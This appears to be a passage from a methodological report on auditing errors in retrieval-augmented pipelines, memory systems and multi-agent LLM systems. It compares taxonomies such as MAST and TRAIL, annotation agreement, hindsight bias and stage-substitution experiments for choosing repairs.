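| Reranking | Relevant passage ranked too low; irrelevant passage ranked too high | 46 | 12.2% | 9–16% |
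| Generation | Answering when no answer is available; fabrication; relying on the model's own knowledge; incomplete answer; misinterpretation; answering a different question; wrong order of events; numerical error | 93 | 24.7% | 21–29% |

This audit's 377 errors are enough to show clearly which stage had the most, but not whether generation or chunking had more. If errors were equally likely in those two stages, a split at least as uneven as 93 to 77 would occur about a quarter of the time.

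Retrieval also has the highest failure rate when the counts are converted to rates for each stage. The pipeline answered 3,108 English questions, and the language model marked 832 answers as wrong. If the labelled answers are typical of those 832, retrieval failed in about 11 percent of the runs in which it had sound passages to search. The rates for generation, chunking and reranking are about 8, 5 and 4 percent. These rates also assume that no stage failed in the runs with correct answers, which nobody checked.

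### Where one stage ends and the next begins

Retrieval's lead depends partly on how annotators separate it from chunking. One question asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The passage with the answer called it "the country", because chunking had cut it off from the sentence that named the Philippines. The retriever gave the passage a low score and did not return it. Leung and colleagues count this as a chunking error, but another annotator could reasonably call it a retrieval error, since the right passage existed. They acknowledge that the two stages are hard to tell apart. A panel that could not agree on such cases could report chunking and retrieval errors together, which make up 63 percent of all errors.

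Questions with no answer in the documents cause a similar problem. The pipeline should decline to answer them, but three of the paper's examples show it answering anyway:

- Asked how a cleaning company safeguards its assets, it drew on unrelated text in an overlong passage. The paper labels this a chunking error.
- Asked where a retailer's shares trade, it named the New York Stock Exchange because irrelevant passages mentioned New York. The paper labels this a reranking error.
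- Asked how much a farming company raised in December 2018, it replied that the company had raised nothing. The paper labels this a generation error.

In all three cases, the generation stage should have abstained, because even perfect chunking and reranking could only have given it passages without an answer. A rubric therefore has to define what counts as sound input for unanswerable questions. Otherwise, annotators will attribute a single weakness of the generation stage to three different stages.

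Audits are also hard to compare when pipelines divide the work into different stages. The two modules that retrieved and filtered passages in the 2003 system caused 3.2 percent of its errors, while retrieval caused 42.7 percent in the newer pipeline. But the 2003 system chose and expanded its keywords in two separate modules. The newer pipeline compares the question directly with the passages during retrieval, so a mismatch in vocabulary counts as a retrieval error. Including errors from the two keyword modules raises the 2003 retrieval figure to 37.8 percent.

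That total is also higher than the 36.4 percent for expected answer type, the largest single source of errors in 2003. Merging four modules would therefore have changed which stage ranked first without changing any label. A team should set its stage boundaries before it counts errors, ideally so that a developer can repair each stage separately.

A team may prefer broad stages because annotators can label them more consistently. *MemTrace* includes a memory system called EverMemOS, which searches its stored memories and then uses a language model to judge whether the results are sufficient. If the model finds them insufficient, the system rewrites the query and searches again. When the model wrongly accepts poor results, the fault could lie with the first search or with the model's judgement. *MemTrace* records the whole sequence as one retrieval operation to avoid such borderline cases,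 but developers then can't tell from a retrieval label which part to repair.

### Tracing an error through a memory system

A memory system stores information from long conversations so that a language model can use it later. An error in storing a fact may cause a wrong answer hundreds of messages later. *MemTrace* covers four such systems. One keeps the conversation in the model's context window, and another stores the raw messages and retrieves them. The other two, Mem0 and EverMemOS, extract information from the messages and store it.

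All five annotators belonged to the research team. They had more than ten pages of guidelines and marked the earliest faulty operation that decided the outcome. They assumed that every later operation would work perfectly once this fault was fixed, so fixing it might not be enough in practice.

The record of a run contained more than 2,200 operations and pieces of data on average, so the annotators used software that displayed small parts of it. In the first round, disagreement rates between pairs of annotators ranged from 3 to 46 percent. Mem0 and EverMemOS were the hardest to label. The software also suggested an error type and a faulty operation, which may have made the annotators agree more often.

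The four systems failed in different ways. Retrieval errors were frequent in the three systems that retrieve memories, partly because each returned only ten items. All four systems sometimes had the necessary evidence but still answered incorrectly. Mem0 made extraction errors, in which a fact never entered memory, while EverMemOS made very few. Mem0 can also change memories after storing them, which led to a wider variety of errors.

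Some types of error never appeared, which is only weak evidence that the operations involved are reliable. For example, the annotators found no deletion errors, but Mem0 is the only system that deletes memories, and deletions made up about 1 percent of the changes to its memory.

Other zeros came from the annotation guidelines, which let annotators assume that the system storing raw messages made no storage errors and that the context-window system made no retrieval errors. Both assumptions fit the systems' designs. But if a bug had caused the raw-message system to lose messages, annotators who relied on the assumption would have had to blame a later stage.

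The annotators stopped once they had found 40 system errors for each memory system, so the combined 160 errors don't show which operations fail most often overall. The researchers collected 467 apparent errors from the raw-message system and 279 from the context-window system, yet each system contributes 40 to the total. The figures are more useful for judging each system separately, but 40 errors is a small sample. If half of a system's errors were retrieval errors, the 95 percent interval for their share would run from 35 to 65 percent.

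### Failures that are not the system's fault

About three in ten of the apparent failures in *MemTrace* were not real failures. Nearly all of these came from flaws in the benchmarks, where some questions were imprecise and some reference answers lacked support in the conversation or contradicted it. In the few remaining cases, the language model used for grading wrongly rejected answers that were essentially correct but wordy or not specific enough.

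The proportion varies widely. Leung and colleagues rejected only 29 of their 406 cases, or 7 percent. A team therefore has to check its own failures instead of applying a correction from another team's audit.

False failures can also change which stage looks weakest. In the invented pipeline, 24 of the 60 confirmed failures (40 percent) began in retrieval. Suppose that another 26 reports were correct but were marked as failures because their reference answers were faulty, so that about 30 percent of the apparent failures were false. An annotator who trusted the references would not find those answers in the retrieved documents and might blame retrieval all 26 times. Retrieval would then account for 50 of the 86 apparent failures, or 58 percent, and the developers might spend a month improving it even though it had caused no additional failures.

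It is safest to confirm that an error is real before looking for the stage that caused it. For the report on the manufacturer, an annotator would first check in the annual report that the company had 4,610 employees, then check that the pipeline's report gives a different number, and only then open the trace. The rubric also needs a label for cases where this check doesn't confirm an error, so that annotators don't have to invent a system error for them.

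In both studies, the researchers labelled only answers that the language model had rejected, so they did not look for wrong answers that it had accepted. If the model tends to overlook missing details, for instance, the counts of incomplete answers will be too low. A team can test for this by having a person check a random sample of the accepted answers.

### Finding the stage from an answer key

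In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) assigned errors to stages without human annotators. The pipeline answers multiple-choice questions. A planner proposes an answer, an executor answers after seeing it, and a critic reviews both and gives the final answer. Each stage produces a letter, so a program can check it against the answer key. When the final answer is wrong, the program assigns the error to the critic if the executor had the right answer, to the executor if only the planner had it, and to the planner if no stage did.

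Barrak tested eight combinations of three models on 673 questions, which makes 5,384 runs, far more than a small panel could label by hand. The program also applies its rule the same way every time, so there is no disagreement to measure. These are the rates at which the planner's answer was wrong:

| Planner | Programming (PythonIO) | Exam questions (AGIEval) | Logic (LogiQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
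| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | 7.4% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.9% | 13.4% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o | 11.0% | 40.5% | 28.6% |

Much stronger models have since replaced all three, so the rates are out of date. The rates may also reflect the prompt as much as the model. Claude answered 58 percent of the exam questions correctly when it worked alone, but 87 percent as the planner, even though the planner sees only the question. A difference in the instructions or the answer format most likely explains the gap.

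Barrak concludes that the vast majority of unrecoverable failures begin with a flawed plan. The planner's error rates do not establish this, because they include errors that later stages corrected. GPT-4o's first answer was wrong in 213 of 526 runs on the exam questions, but the accuracy figures imply that only about 84 of the 526 runs ended with a wrong answer. Later stages must therefore have corrected at least 129 of the planner's errors.

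The rule also makes the planner responsible whenever all three stages are wrong. But unlike the invented pipeline's writing stage, Barrak's executor and critic both see the original question and can answer it without relying on the stage before them. If all three stages fail, the planner may have misled the others, or the question may have been too hard for every model. A person who read the executor's reasoning might be able to tell whether it had copied the planner's mistake or made its own. The letters alone don't show this, nor do they show whether a stage reached the right letter by bad reasoning.

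Unlike an audit of failed runs, this method shows how often later stages fix or spoil an answer. Among executors, Claude had the highest repair rate, at 10 percent, compared with 2.3 percent for GPT-4o and 1.3 percent for Gemini. But Claude had more to repair, because one of its planners was GPT-4o. The only other executor that received GPT-4o's plans was GPT-4o itself, which may be worse at noticing its own mistakes. A fair comparison would give every executor the same plans.

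Faulty answer keys are a particular danger here because nobody reads the traces. If the key is wrong and all three stages give the true answer, the program records a planner error. Faulty keys can account for a larger share of the apparent errors when the model is better. Gemini's 0.8 percent on programming is three errors in 381 runs, which were three passes through the same 127 questions, so a single wrong key could have produced all three errors.

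The developers of the invented pipeline could still use a program for part of the work. For each question, they would record which document contains the answer and which line the extraction stage should produce. In the manufacturer's case, the program would find that retrieval returned the annual report but that the list lacked the line "employees at end of 2023: 4,610", and it would correctly assign the error to extraction. It would be wrong if retrieval had found the same figure in a different document, so a person should check a sample of its decisions. The annotators could then spend most of their time working out why the extraction stage got the number wrong, which the program cannot do.

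## Audits of agent systems without fixed stages

An agent system chooses each step as it runs. Suppose the developers of the invented pipeline replace it with a manager agent that can send questions to a search agent, draft a report, and search again if the draft has gaps. One run might contain two searches and another fifteen, with drafts in between. As in any pipeline with loops, the annotator can't check the stages in a fixed order.

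### What auditors count instead of stages

Auditors can count errors by role, meaning the agent responsible. This works well if each agent does the same job in every run, because developers can then use the count to decide which prompt to edit. People also find it easier to agree on the agent than on the exact step, as Zhang, Feng and colleagues' students did. But the manager agent plans, delegates, checks and writes, so developers can't tell from a count of 30 manager errors which of these tasks to work on.

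Labelling the faulty step is more precise, but step 12 in one run may not correspond to step 12 in another, so errors can't be totalled by step number across runs. Someone also has to decide what counts as a step. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj et al., 2026) describes an annotation tool that turns traces into nested lists. A manager's request to a worker contains the worker's reply, which may contain several cycles of thinking, searching and reading. The tool leaves a step unselected if it contains finer ones, so that annotators don't label the same work twice. The error count still depends on which level they label. In one of the paper's runs, a worker spent four search cycles on each of two useless answers, which makes two errors if the unit is the reply and eight if it is the cycle.

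Auditors can also count failures by phase. MAST, the taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues that Li and colleagues compared with their own, links each type of failure to the period before, during or after execution. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026), which applies MAST to systems that adapt their own structure, notes that some failures span several phases. Wang and colleagues' spans, which they labelled by kind of work, are similar to phases but finer.

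The remaining option is to count failures by type, such as repeating a finished step. Any agent can make this kind of error at any time, so auditors can compare systems that are built quite differently. But the type of failure doesn't show where to make a repair. If annotators record the agent and phase along with the type, the team can later count failures by any of the three.

### How Cemri and colleagues built MAST

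MAST (2025) counts failures by type. Six experts each spent more than 20 hours reading and open coding a total of 150 traces from systems of cooperating agents. If only one expert read each trace, that is roughly 48 minutes per trace.

An earlier workshop version, *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, used four annotators, covered five systems and listed 18 failure modes in four categories. The later taxonomy has 14 modes in three categories.

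To test the definitions, three annotators labelled five traces in each of three rounds and revised the taxonomy between rounds. They spent about ten hours settling disagreements, or about 40 minutes per trace. Kappa reached 0.88 in the final rounds and was 0.79 on systems that weren't used to build the taxonomy.

The lower figure, from unfamiliar systems, is probably the better guide for another team. Neither figure shows that people can apply all 14 modes consistently. Five modes each make up less than 3 percent of the labels in the published dataset, so some of them may hardly have appeared in 15 traces.

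Cemri and colleagues then had a language model label 1,642 traces. Its kappa against human labels was 0.77. These are the resulting shares, from the October 2025 version:

| Category | Share of labels | Most frequent modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design issues | 44.2% | Repeating a step (15.7%); not recognising when to stop (12.4%); disobeying the task specification (11.8%) |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 32.3% | Acting against one's own stated reasoning (13.2%); drifting from the task (7.4%); not asking for clarification (6.8%) |
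| Task verification | 23.5% | Incorrect verification (9.1%); no or incomplete verification (8.2%); stopping too early (6.2%) |

With so many traces, sampling error is small, so the language model's labeling mistakes matter more. If it labels repetition slightly too often, for example, repetition may not be more common than acting against stated reasoning.

The category names also imply causes. Repeating a step counts as a system design issue, but a developer could stop it by adding a check to the program or by switching to a model that keeps better track of its work. The 44.2 percent therefore includes failures that could be fixed without a redesign.

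The shares also do not carry over to a new system. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) proposes a method for investigating faults that moves control and verification out of the language model and into ordinary code. It concludes that this eliminates the system design and verification failures "that account for over two-thirds of observed failures". That figure is the sum of shares that Cemri and colleagues published for their own collection. Only an audit of the new method's own traces could show how many failures the change removes.

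### Why the shares differ between systems and versions

Cemri and colleagues found that each system had its own pattern of failures. Agents working on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated phone apps, often stopped too early. OpenManus, a general-purpose agent system, tended to repeat steps. HyperAgent, which repairs software, repeated steps and also verified results incorrectly. MetaGPT and ChatDev both write programs, but MetaGPT had far fewer design and misalignment failures and more verification failures.

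Some of these patterns may follow from how the agents are connected. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares ways of organising agents that estimate probabilities. When the agents criticised one another's answers, a correct minority gave in to pressure to agree. When they worked in a fixed sequence, the later agents committed to a confident figure without checking that real evidence supported it. The paper concludes that developers could predict such failures from a system's specification alone. Individual cases like these make the idea plausible, but testing it would require writing down the predictions before running the system.

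In another case, the agents converged on a figure midway between their estimates, which did not fit any single MAST mode. The paper chose mode 2.4 as the closest and described it as agents holding different interpretations of the same target, but MAST defines mode 2.4 as withholding information. A team that borrows a taxonomy should copy the definitions into its rubric rather than rely on the mode numbers or names.

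The overall shares have also changed between versions of MAST. The figures for the first version come from Gradient Flow's *Why Your Multi-Agent AI Keeps Failing*, and those for April from Augment Code's *why multi agent llm systems fail and how to fix them*.

| Category | First version | April 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design issues | 37% | 41.8% | 44.2% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 31% | 36.9% | 32.3% |
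| Task verification | 31% | 21.3% | 23.5% |

Between April and October, the order of the categories stayed the same and no category's share changed by more than five percentage points. The whole fall in misalignment came from one mode, not asking for clarification, which went from 11.7 to 6.8 percent. The category called "specification issues" in April had been renamed "system design issues" by October.

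The main change was in the traces. The April version covered a little over 200 tasks and the October version 1,642 traces, and there is no reason to expect both to have the same mixture of systems, tasks and models. Systems differ in how they fail, so the mixture affects each error category's share of the combined labels. Suppose verification failures make up 10 percent of one system's labels and 40 percent of another's. If each system contributes half of the labels, the combined share is 25 percent. If the first contributes three quarters, the combined share falls to 17.5 percent without any change in either system.

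The versions are also easy to confuse. Augment Code presents the April percentages as if they came from the October version's collection of more than 1,600 traces. This mistake is harmless because the figures are close. But a reader who compared the first version with the October one might take the fall from 31 to 23.5 percent as evidence that agents had become better at verification, when the choice of traces could explain the entire change.

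### Frequent errors with little effect

MAST counts a harmless repetition the same as a fatal one. In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) also asked annotators to rate each error's impact as low, medium or high, along with recording its location, category, evidence and a description. Four people with experience in software engineering and debugging labelled 148 traces. Some traces came from a manager agent and a search agent answering research questions, and the rest came from a single agent repairing software. The annotators found 841 errors, or 5.7 per trace, and only four traces had none.

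Labelling took 30 minutes for a research trace and 40 for a software trace, and annotators earned $12.66 per trace, or about $1,900 for the whole set. Four rounds of checking by machine-learning researchers raised the total time to about 110 and 120 minutes per trace, or roughly 275 hours for the set. A team that budgeted only for labelling would therefore underestimate the work by a factor of three or more. The annotators didn't check claims against anything outside the trace, which would have taken longer, so they would have missed an agent that faithfully repeated a false statement from a website.

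Deshpande and colleagues report high agreement because reviewers changed the labels of only about 5 percent of the 1,141 spans (recorded operations, such as model calls or tool calls) they checked. This low rate of changes is weaker evidence of agreement than a kappa from independent labels, because the reviewers could see the original labels. Also, only 29 percent of spans in the full dataset contain an error. If the checked spans are typical and all the changes were to spans with errors, the reviewers changed the labels of nearly one in five of those.

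Output-generation errors, which consist of formatting errors and failures to follow instructions, made up 353 of the 841 errors, or 42 percent. The annotators rated about 44 percent of them as low in impact. In one example, an agent meant to print the structure of a code repository but printed its first 20 characters, one per line. A team that just repaired the most frequent type of error would spend much of its time on low-impact errors like this one.

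Output-generation errors still matter after the low-impact ones are set aside. About 200 of them have medium or high impact, and these would make up 29 percent of all errors at those levels even if every error in the other categories had at least medium impact.

Part of the total is also artificial, because Deshpande and colleagues gave the software agent extra instructions, such as limits on output length, to provoke more errors.

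A formatting error that is trivial in one system can also be fatal in another. *MASLab* (2025), a shared codebase for testing multi-agent methods, examines AgentVerse, which begins by having a language model recruit a team of agents. The model has to list a set number of agents in an exact format, and if it gets the format wrong, the run may produce no answer. With a small model, Qwen-2.5-14B, format errors caused about a fifth of the failures on difficult science questions, 53 percent on a broad set of exam questions and 57 percent on mathematics. *MASLab* chose this case because it was an outlier, but it shows why annotators should rate an error's impact in the system they are auditing and not assume that a type of error is minor.

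TRAIL contains few system execution errors, such as failed calls to an outside service, but Deshpande and colleagues warn that these can be catastrophic because an agent often can't recover from them, whereas it can recover from misreading a tool's output. Since counting is a poor way to prioritize such errors, a team could list every high-impact error individually, however rare its type, and read those traces first.

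Like most labels of decisive errors, the impact ratings are opinions, because nobody reran the agents without the errors.

### Labelling successful runs without knowing the outcome

Annotators who know that a run failed are looking for the reason, so hindsight bias may lead them to blame an ambiguous step. *Annotrace* describes a run with steps that an annotator could easily have blamed if it had failed. A manager agent had to answer a question from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining several facts. It twice asked a worker for notable American character actors and got Charlie Chaplin and then Marlon Brando, neither of whom helped answer the question. It then asked who owned the radio station KWPW, and another worker found the name Bill McCutcheon. When the manager asked whether McCutcheon was an actor, the worker's reasoning described him as a software engineer, but its answer was yes.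 The manager gave McCutcheon as its final answer, which was correct.

Most annotators would probably have blamed the contradictory check if the answer had been wrong, but in this run the answer was correct despite it. A team that reads only failed runs never sees such cases.

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, looked systematically for such failures in debates where three to seven agents answer a question separately, then read one another's answers and revise their own for up to five rounds. They used a language model to help build a taxonomy from 3,211 failed debates and to label those debates. Three people independently annotated 200 of them, first in free text and then with the taxonomy. About 93 percent of the errors described in free text fitted one of the taxonomy's detailed categories.

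The researchers also had a language model label errors in 500 successful debates. They required it to support each error with a quotation, allowed it to report none, and didn't show it the outcome or the correct answer. It found at least one error in 91.2 percent of the debates, with an average of 2.4. The table compares these debates with failed ones from the same six sets of questions.

| Type of error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
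|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Recovery from earlier mistakes | 37% | 94% |
| Reaching consensus | 51% | 93% |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Premature consensus (a consensus error) | 20% | 71% |
| Persistent wrong framing (a recovery error) | 8% | 60% |

Reasoning errors appear in 35 percent of the failed debates but are just as common in the successful ones, so they may not be what makes a debate fail. An auditor who read only the failures would miss this and might decide to work on reasoning. Pitre and colleagues conclude that the key difference between successful and failed debates is whether the agents recover from their errors.

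The comparison is imperfect because only the successful debates were labelled blind. The instructions for the failed debates assumed that something had gone wrong, which encourages the labelling model to find failures of recovery. The model reported more minor problems under the blind instructions. For example, communication errors appeared in 35 percent of successful debates but only 18 percent of failed ones. Pitre and colleagues acknowledge this and interpret only the large gaps. The equal rates for reasoning errors are therefore uncertain too, since a stricter standard for the successful debates might have revealed a difference.

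Even the large gaps may partly reflect hindsight. To train a warning system, the researchers collected another 304 debates in pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect debate on the same question. This time a language model labelled the debates without knowing which were correct. It found premature consensus in 134 debates and failed recovery after disagreement in 136 of the 303 it could decide. Both errors were about equally common in correct and incorrect debates.

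Premature consensus was 3.5 times as common in failures when the failures were labeled on the assumption that they had failed, but about equally common in failures and successes when both were labeled without knowledge of the outcome. Hindsight is one explanation. Another is that failed debates tend to involve harder questions, a difference that the pairing removed. The blind labels also came from a different model using modified definitions. For instance, the original definition of failed recovery mentioned the correct final answer, so a blind annotator could not have applied it. The study can't separate these explanations, but developers should be wary of treating the table as a reason to redesign a system to prevent premature consensus.

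An audit team can avoid much of this problem by mixing successful and failed runs, removing the grades and reference answers, and applying one rubric to all of them. Suppose the agent version of the invented system also fails on 60 of 200 questions, and annotators find vague search queries in 30 of the 60 failures. That might make vague queries the most common error. If annotators also find vague queries in 30 of 60 successful runs, improving the queries is unlikely to be the most useful repair. An error found in 15 of the failures and 2 of the successes is a more promising place to start, even though it is half as common among the failures.

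An error that is equally common in failed and successful runs can still be harmful. A vague query might do no damage on easy questions but cause failures on hard ones, so pairs of runs on the same question are more informative where the team can get them. Annotators can't stay blind to the outcome throughout, because they can't identify the decisive error without knowing that the run failed. They can label all the errors first and learn the outcome only when they have to choose the decisive one. Reading 60 successful runs as well as the 60 failures would double the annotators' work.

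### Failures that occur together

Pitre and colleagues allow several labels per debate because errors often occur together. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, counted how often this happens. They gave two copies of a model different halves of the information needed to solve a puzzle, such as a maze, and let them exchange messages. A single copy with all the information could usually solve the puzzle, so when the pair failed, the cause was usually poor collaboration.

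Sun and colleagues divided the conversation into four stages. These are things a successful pair has to do, not steps in a program, so they apply to conversations of any length or order:

- Grounding: the agents only make claims that they can trace to information one of them has.
- Querying: at least one agent asks the other for a specific fact.
- Integration: the agents combine both halves in an explicit statement before they decide.
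- Re-derivation: the agent that receives a proposed answer works it out again before either of them ends the conversation.

A language model judged each stage separately in every run. These are the numbers of stages missing from the failed runs:

| Stages that failed | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| None | 12.8% |
| One | 20.2% |
| Two | 22.5% |
| Three | 22.7% |
| Four | 21.8% |

In 67 percent of the failed runs, at least two stages failed, and the average was 2.2 failed stages. In those runs, an annotator limited to one label per run would have to choose between candidates. In another 12.8 percent, all four stages were sound but the pair still failed, so the taxonomy doesn't explain the failure.

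Failures in integration and re-derivation overlapped most. Of the failed runs in which either stage was missing, 67 percent were missing both. For grounding and querying, the overlap was 37 percent. Querying was the only stage that often failed alone, in 13.9 percent of failed runs, while integration never did. Counting failures by stage would hide these overlaps and might lead a developer to treat integration as a separate problem with its own fix.

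Counts of how often failures occur together don't show which failure caused which. In one run on a street map, an agent confused rows with columns and listed walls that weren't there. Its partner corrected some coordinates but never questioned the walls, which shaped the route they agreed on. A person reading that trace can follow the error from one message to the next.

The labels are also more reliable for some stages than others. Four experts labelled 100 runs without seeing the model's judgements. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.69 for integration, 0.65 for querying, 0.57 for re-derivation and 0.40 for grounding, where they had to spot every invented fact in a long conversation. Grounding is also the stage that Sun and colleagues consider the clearest single difference between failed and successful runs.

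### Would better models remove these failures?

Cemri and colleagues argue that better language models alone won't be enough to prevent failures. They compare agent systems with human organisations, in which capable people can still fail because the organisation is badly designed. In their own trials, changes to prompts and team structure did not remove most failures either. Their argument is a conjecture about future models, because the MAST traces came from models that were current in 2025 or earlier. Differences between the systems show that design matters, but they don't show whether it will still matter when the models improve.

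More recent evidence supports part of the claim. Sun and colleagues tested eleven models and found that the share of performance lost through collaboration fell steadily with model capability. The weakest models lost about half of what they could achieve alone, and even the strongest, which included GPT-5, lost something overall. A prompt with one instruction for each of the four stages recovered about 38 percent of the loss (95 percent interval, 24 to 52 percent), so changing the design helped even with the same models.

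The same results give some reason to doubt that the conjecture will hold in the long run. Pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and pairs of DeepSeek-V4-Pro did slightly better than a single copy on one family of puzzles, constraint satisfaction. The loss shrinks as models improve and has already disappeared in some cases, so it might become negligible. None of the eleven models is among today's strongest, and the puzzles are much simpler than the work companies give to teams of agents.

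Pitre and colleagues found that the choice of model had no detectable effect on premature consensus, wrong framing or ignored corrections. Neither did team size, explicit roles or a supervising agent, so the result isn't evidence that better design matters more than better models. Access to evidence helped most. On two sets of questions that require combining facts, letting agents retrieve documents reduced the failure rate from 74.6 to 36.4 percent. The debating agents were open-weight models with at most about 120 billion parameters, and the finding may not hold for much stronger ones.

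Recalculating the MAST shares with a newer model would not settle the question, because the shares would stay the same if the newer model halved every type of failure. A better test would run the same systems on the same tasks with an older and a newer model, and compare the percentage of runs that contain each type of failure.

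## Experiments that test whether the most frequent error is the one to fix

To choose a repair, developers need to know what would happen if one stage worked better. Error counts describe only past runs, so using them to predict this requires extra assumptions, such as the independence used to predict gains for the invented pipeline. Developers can instead test a repair by changing one stage, rerunning the later ones and counting how many more reports are correct.

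### Stage sensitivity

Stage sensitivity is the drop in the final error rate when someone alters one stage and reruns the rest. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, defines it for the steps inside a single language model, such as splitting text into tokens and selecting the next one. The definition works equally well for a pipeline:

$$\Delta_j = \mathbb{E}[E(Y, x)] - \mathbb{E}[E(Y^{I_j}, x)]$$

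$x$ is a question, $Y$ is the normal output, and $Y^{I_j}$ is the output after an intervention $I_j$ at stage $j$. $E$ is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one. The averages are taken over all the questions and, if the models choose words partly at random, over repeated runs of each question. If the invented pipeline's error rate falls from 30 to 21 percent when someone corrects the extraction stage's lists, the sensitivity is 9 percentage points. A negative value means the intervention raised the error rate.

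The gain from fixing a stage depends on the fix as much as on the stage. Correcting the lists by hand might gain 9 points, a new prompt 2, and a stronger model 6.

A positive value also doesn't make the stage the sole cause of the errors, as Boman points out. Suppose that in ten failed runs the extraction list contains the correct line, "employees at end of 2023: 4,610", and a stray line with no date, "employees: 4,120", which the writing stage uses. Removing the stray line would correct all ten reports, and so would making the writing stage prefer dated figures. Each stage then has a sensitivity of ten runs, so the two sensitivities add up to twenty although only ten runs failed. Conversely, if two stages each make an error that would spoil the report by itself, correcting only one leaves the report wrong, and both sensitivities are zero.

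### Stage substitution, step by step

In stage substitution, the intervention is a correct output. "Correct" has to mean the best output that the stage could have produced from the input it received, because otherwise the person making the correction also repairs earlier stages. The developers of the invented pipeline could proceed as follows:

1. For the 24 runs where retrieval failed first, a person searches the same collection and picks the five documents that the stage should have returned. The developers run extraction and writing on those documents.
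2. For the 22 runs where extraction failed first, a person writes the list that the stage should have produced from the documents it had. The developers rerun only the writing stage.
3. For the 14 runs where writing failed first, a person writes the report from the list. There is nothing left to rerun, and all 14 reports come out right because the lists were sound.
4. As a control, the developers rerun each failed stage on its original input without changing anything, followed by any later stages.

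The people who write the corrections shouldn't see the reference answers. Someone who knows that the answer is 4,610 may write a list containing only that number, which is much easier to turn into a report than the usual list of 30 facts.

With five reruns of each case, the average results might look like this:

| Stage | First errors | Correct after an unchanged rerun | Correct after substitution | Difference |
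|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 24 | 1 | 12 | 11 |
| Extraction | 22 | 3 | 19 | 16 |
| Writing | 14 | 8 | 14 | 6 |

Retrieval has the most first errors, but extraction is the better stage to repair, because half of the questions that cause a retrieval error also cause an error at a later stage. The control shows, as the labels could not, that more than half of the writing errors disappear on a second try, so the developers might reduce them by generating two reports and comparing them, without changing the prompt. The control also helps the developers avoid crediting a useless change. If a new extraction prompt fixes 5 of the 22 runs, that is only 2 more than would have succeeded anyway.

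Chance affects these counts through both the reruns and the choice of questions. The writing stage may handle a corrected list properly on one rerun and garble it on the next, so a single rerun of the 22 extraction cases could easily give 17 or 21 successes instead of 19. Repeating the reruns reduces this variation, but not the variation due to the choice of questions. If corrections to the two stages were equally useful, a split at least as uneven as 19 to 12 would still occur 28 percent of the time, and only more failed runs would show whether correcting one stage is more useful.

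At an assumed 15 minutes each, the 60 corrections take 15 hours, compared with 22 hours for one annotator to label the traces. The same annotator could probably make the corrections faster, having already found the faulty line and the evidence against it. Repeating everything five times takes 1,000 stage runs, compared with 600 for the original test of 200 questions. A complete sensitivity estimate would also include some of the 140 successful runs, since a few would fail on a rerun and a correct intermediate output might prevent those failures.

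### Corrections to an image-captioning system

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) reports this kind of experiment on a system that captions photographs. A visual detector lists words for what is in the picture. A language model, which is not given the picture, turns the words into 500 candidate captions, and a reranker picks the one that fits best. Paid online workers judged the captions of 1,000 photographs, corrected the output of each component, and judged the resulting captions. Those who corrected the language model's captions were not shown the photographs either.

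| Corrected component | Satisfactory captions | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 10.2 |
| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 15.8 |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 |

The system's designers had expected the detector to matter most, and an error count could have supported that view, because more than half of the objects on the detector's lists were wrong. A count could also have pointed to the language model, since the workers rejected a quarter of the system's chosen captions as badly worded or implausible. Yet removing such captions gained only 1.5 points, because most of them had other faults that a better language model could not have fixed. The reranker's errors were frequent too, so a count would not necessarily have misled the designers, but they could not have used it to choose which of the three problems to work on.

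Some corrections made the captions worse. In one case, the detector wrongly listed a computer in a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. After workers removed the computer, the language model produced a caption about a person because it assigned a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses. Correcting only the detector's activity words lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8 to 57.1 percent. That difference could be due to chance, but the teddy bear case shows how correcting the detector could make captions worse. A developer who improved the detector without improving the language model would get only part of the benefit.

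The full set of corrections cost $1,850, or $1.85 per photograph. Nearly half of that went to correcting the language model, the component with the smallest gain, and $250 went to correcting the reranker. These gains are upper limits, because no real reranker would choose as well as a majority of people. Nushi and colleagues suggest inserting only some of the human corrections to simulate an imperfect repair. This would help a team that expects a new prompt to remove perhaps half of a stage's errors.

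### Repairs guided by MAST

Cemri and colleagues made real repairs to ChatDev, using their MAST taxonomy to choose them. Changing the rules for the agents' roles raised its success rate by 9.4 percent, and adding a check of the overall goal raised it by 15.6 percent. If these gains are percentage points, they match three and five more successes in 32 tasks, the smallest number of tasks that fits both.

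On a test of that size, even the larger gain is uncertain. Suppose each version attempted each task once, and the new check fixed five tasks and broke none. If the check had no effect, a result at least that one-sided would occur 6 percent of the time. With three tasks fixed and none broken, it would occur 25 percent of the time. The evidence is weaker if the changes also broke some tasks.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that the underlying language model stayed the same, so a better model cannot explain the gains. It treats the trials as evidence of plausible repairs within the frameworks tested, not as instructions for other systems. The trials also don't establish whether frequency is a good guide to which failure to fix. To test that, developers would have to put equal effort into fixing a frequent failure and a rare one and compare the gains.

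A tutorial by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) describes a later repair to a small agent system built with LangChain. After their automatic annotator had labelled the system's failures, they replaced a redundant agent with one the system lacked and gave the agents a memory of earlier steps. Performance improved by 53 percent with the same language model. That could mean a relative gain, such as from 30 to 46 percent correct, or a gain of 53 percentage points, such as from 30 to 83 percent. They made the changes together, so the result can't show which one helped.

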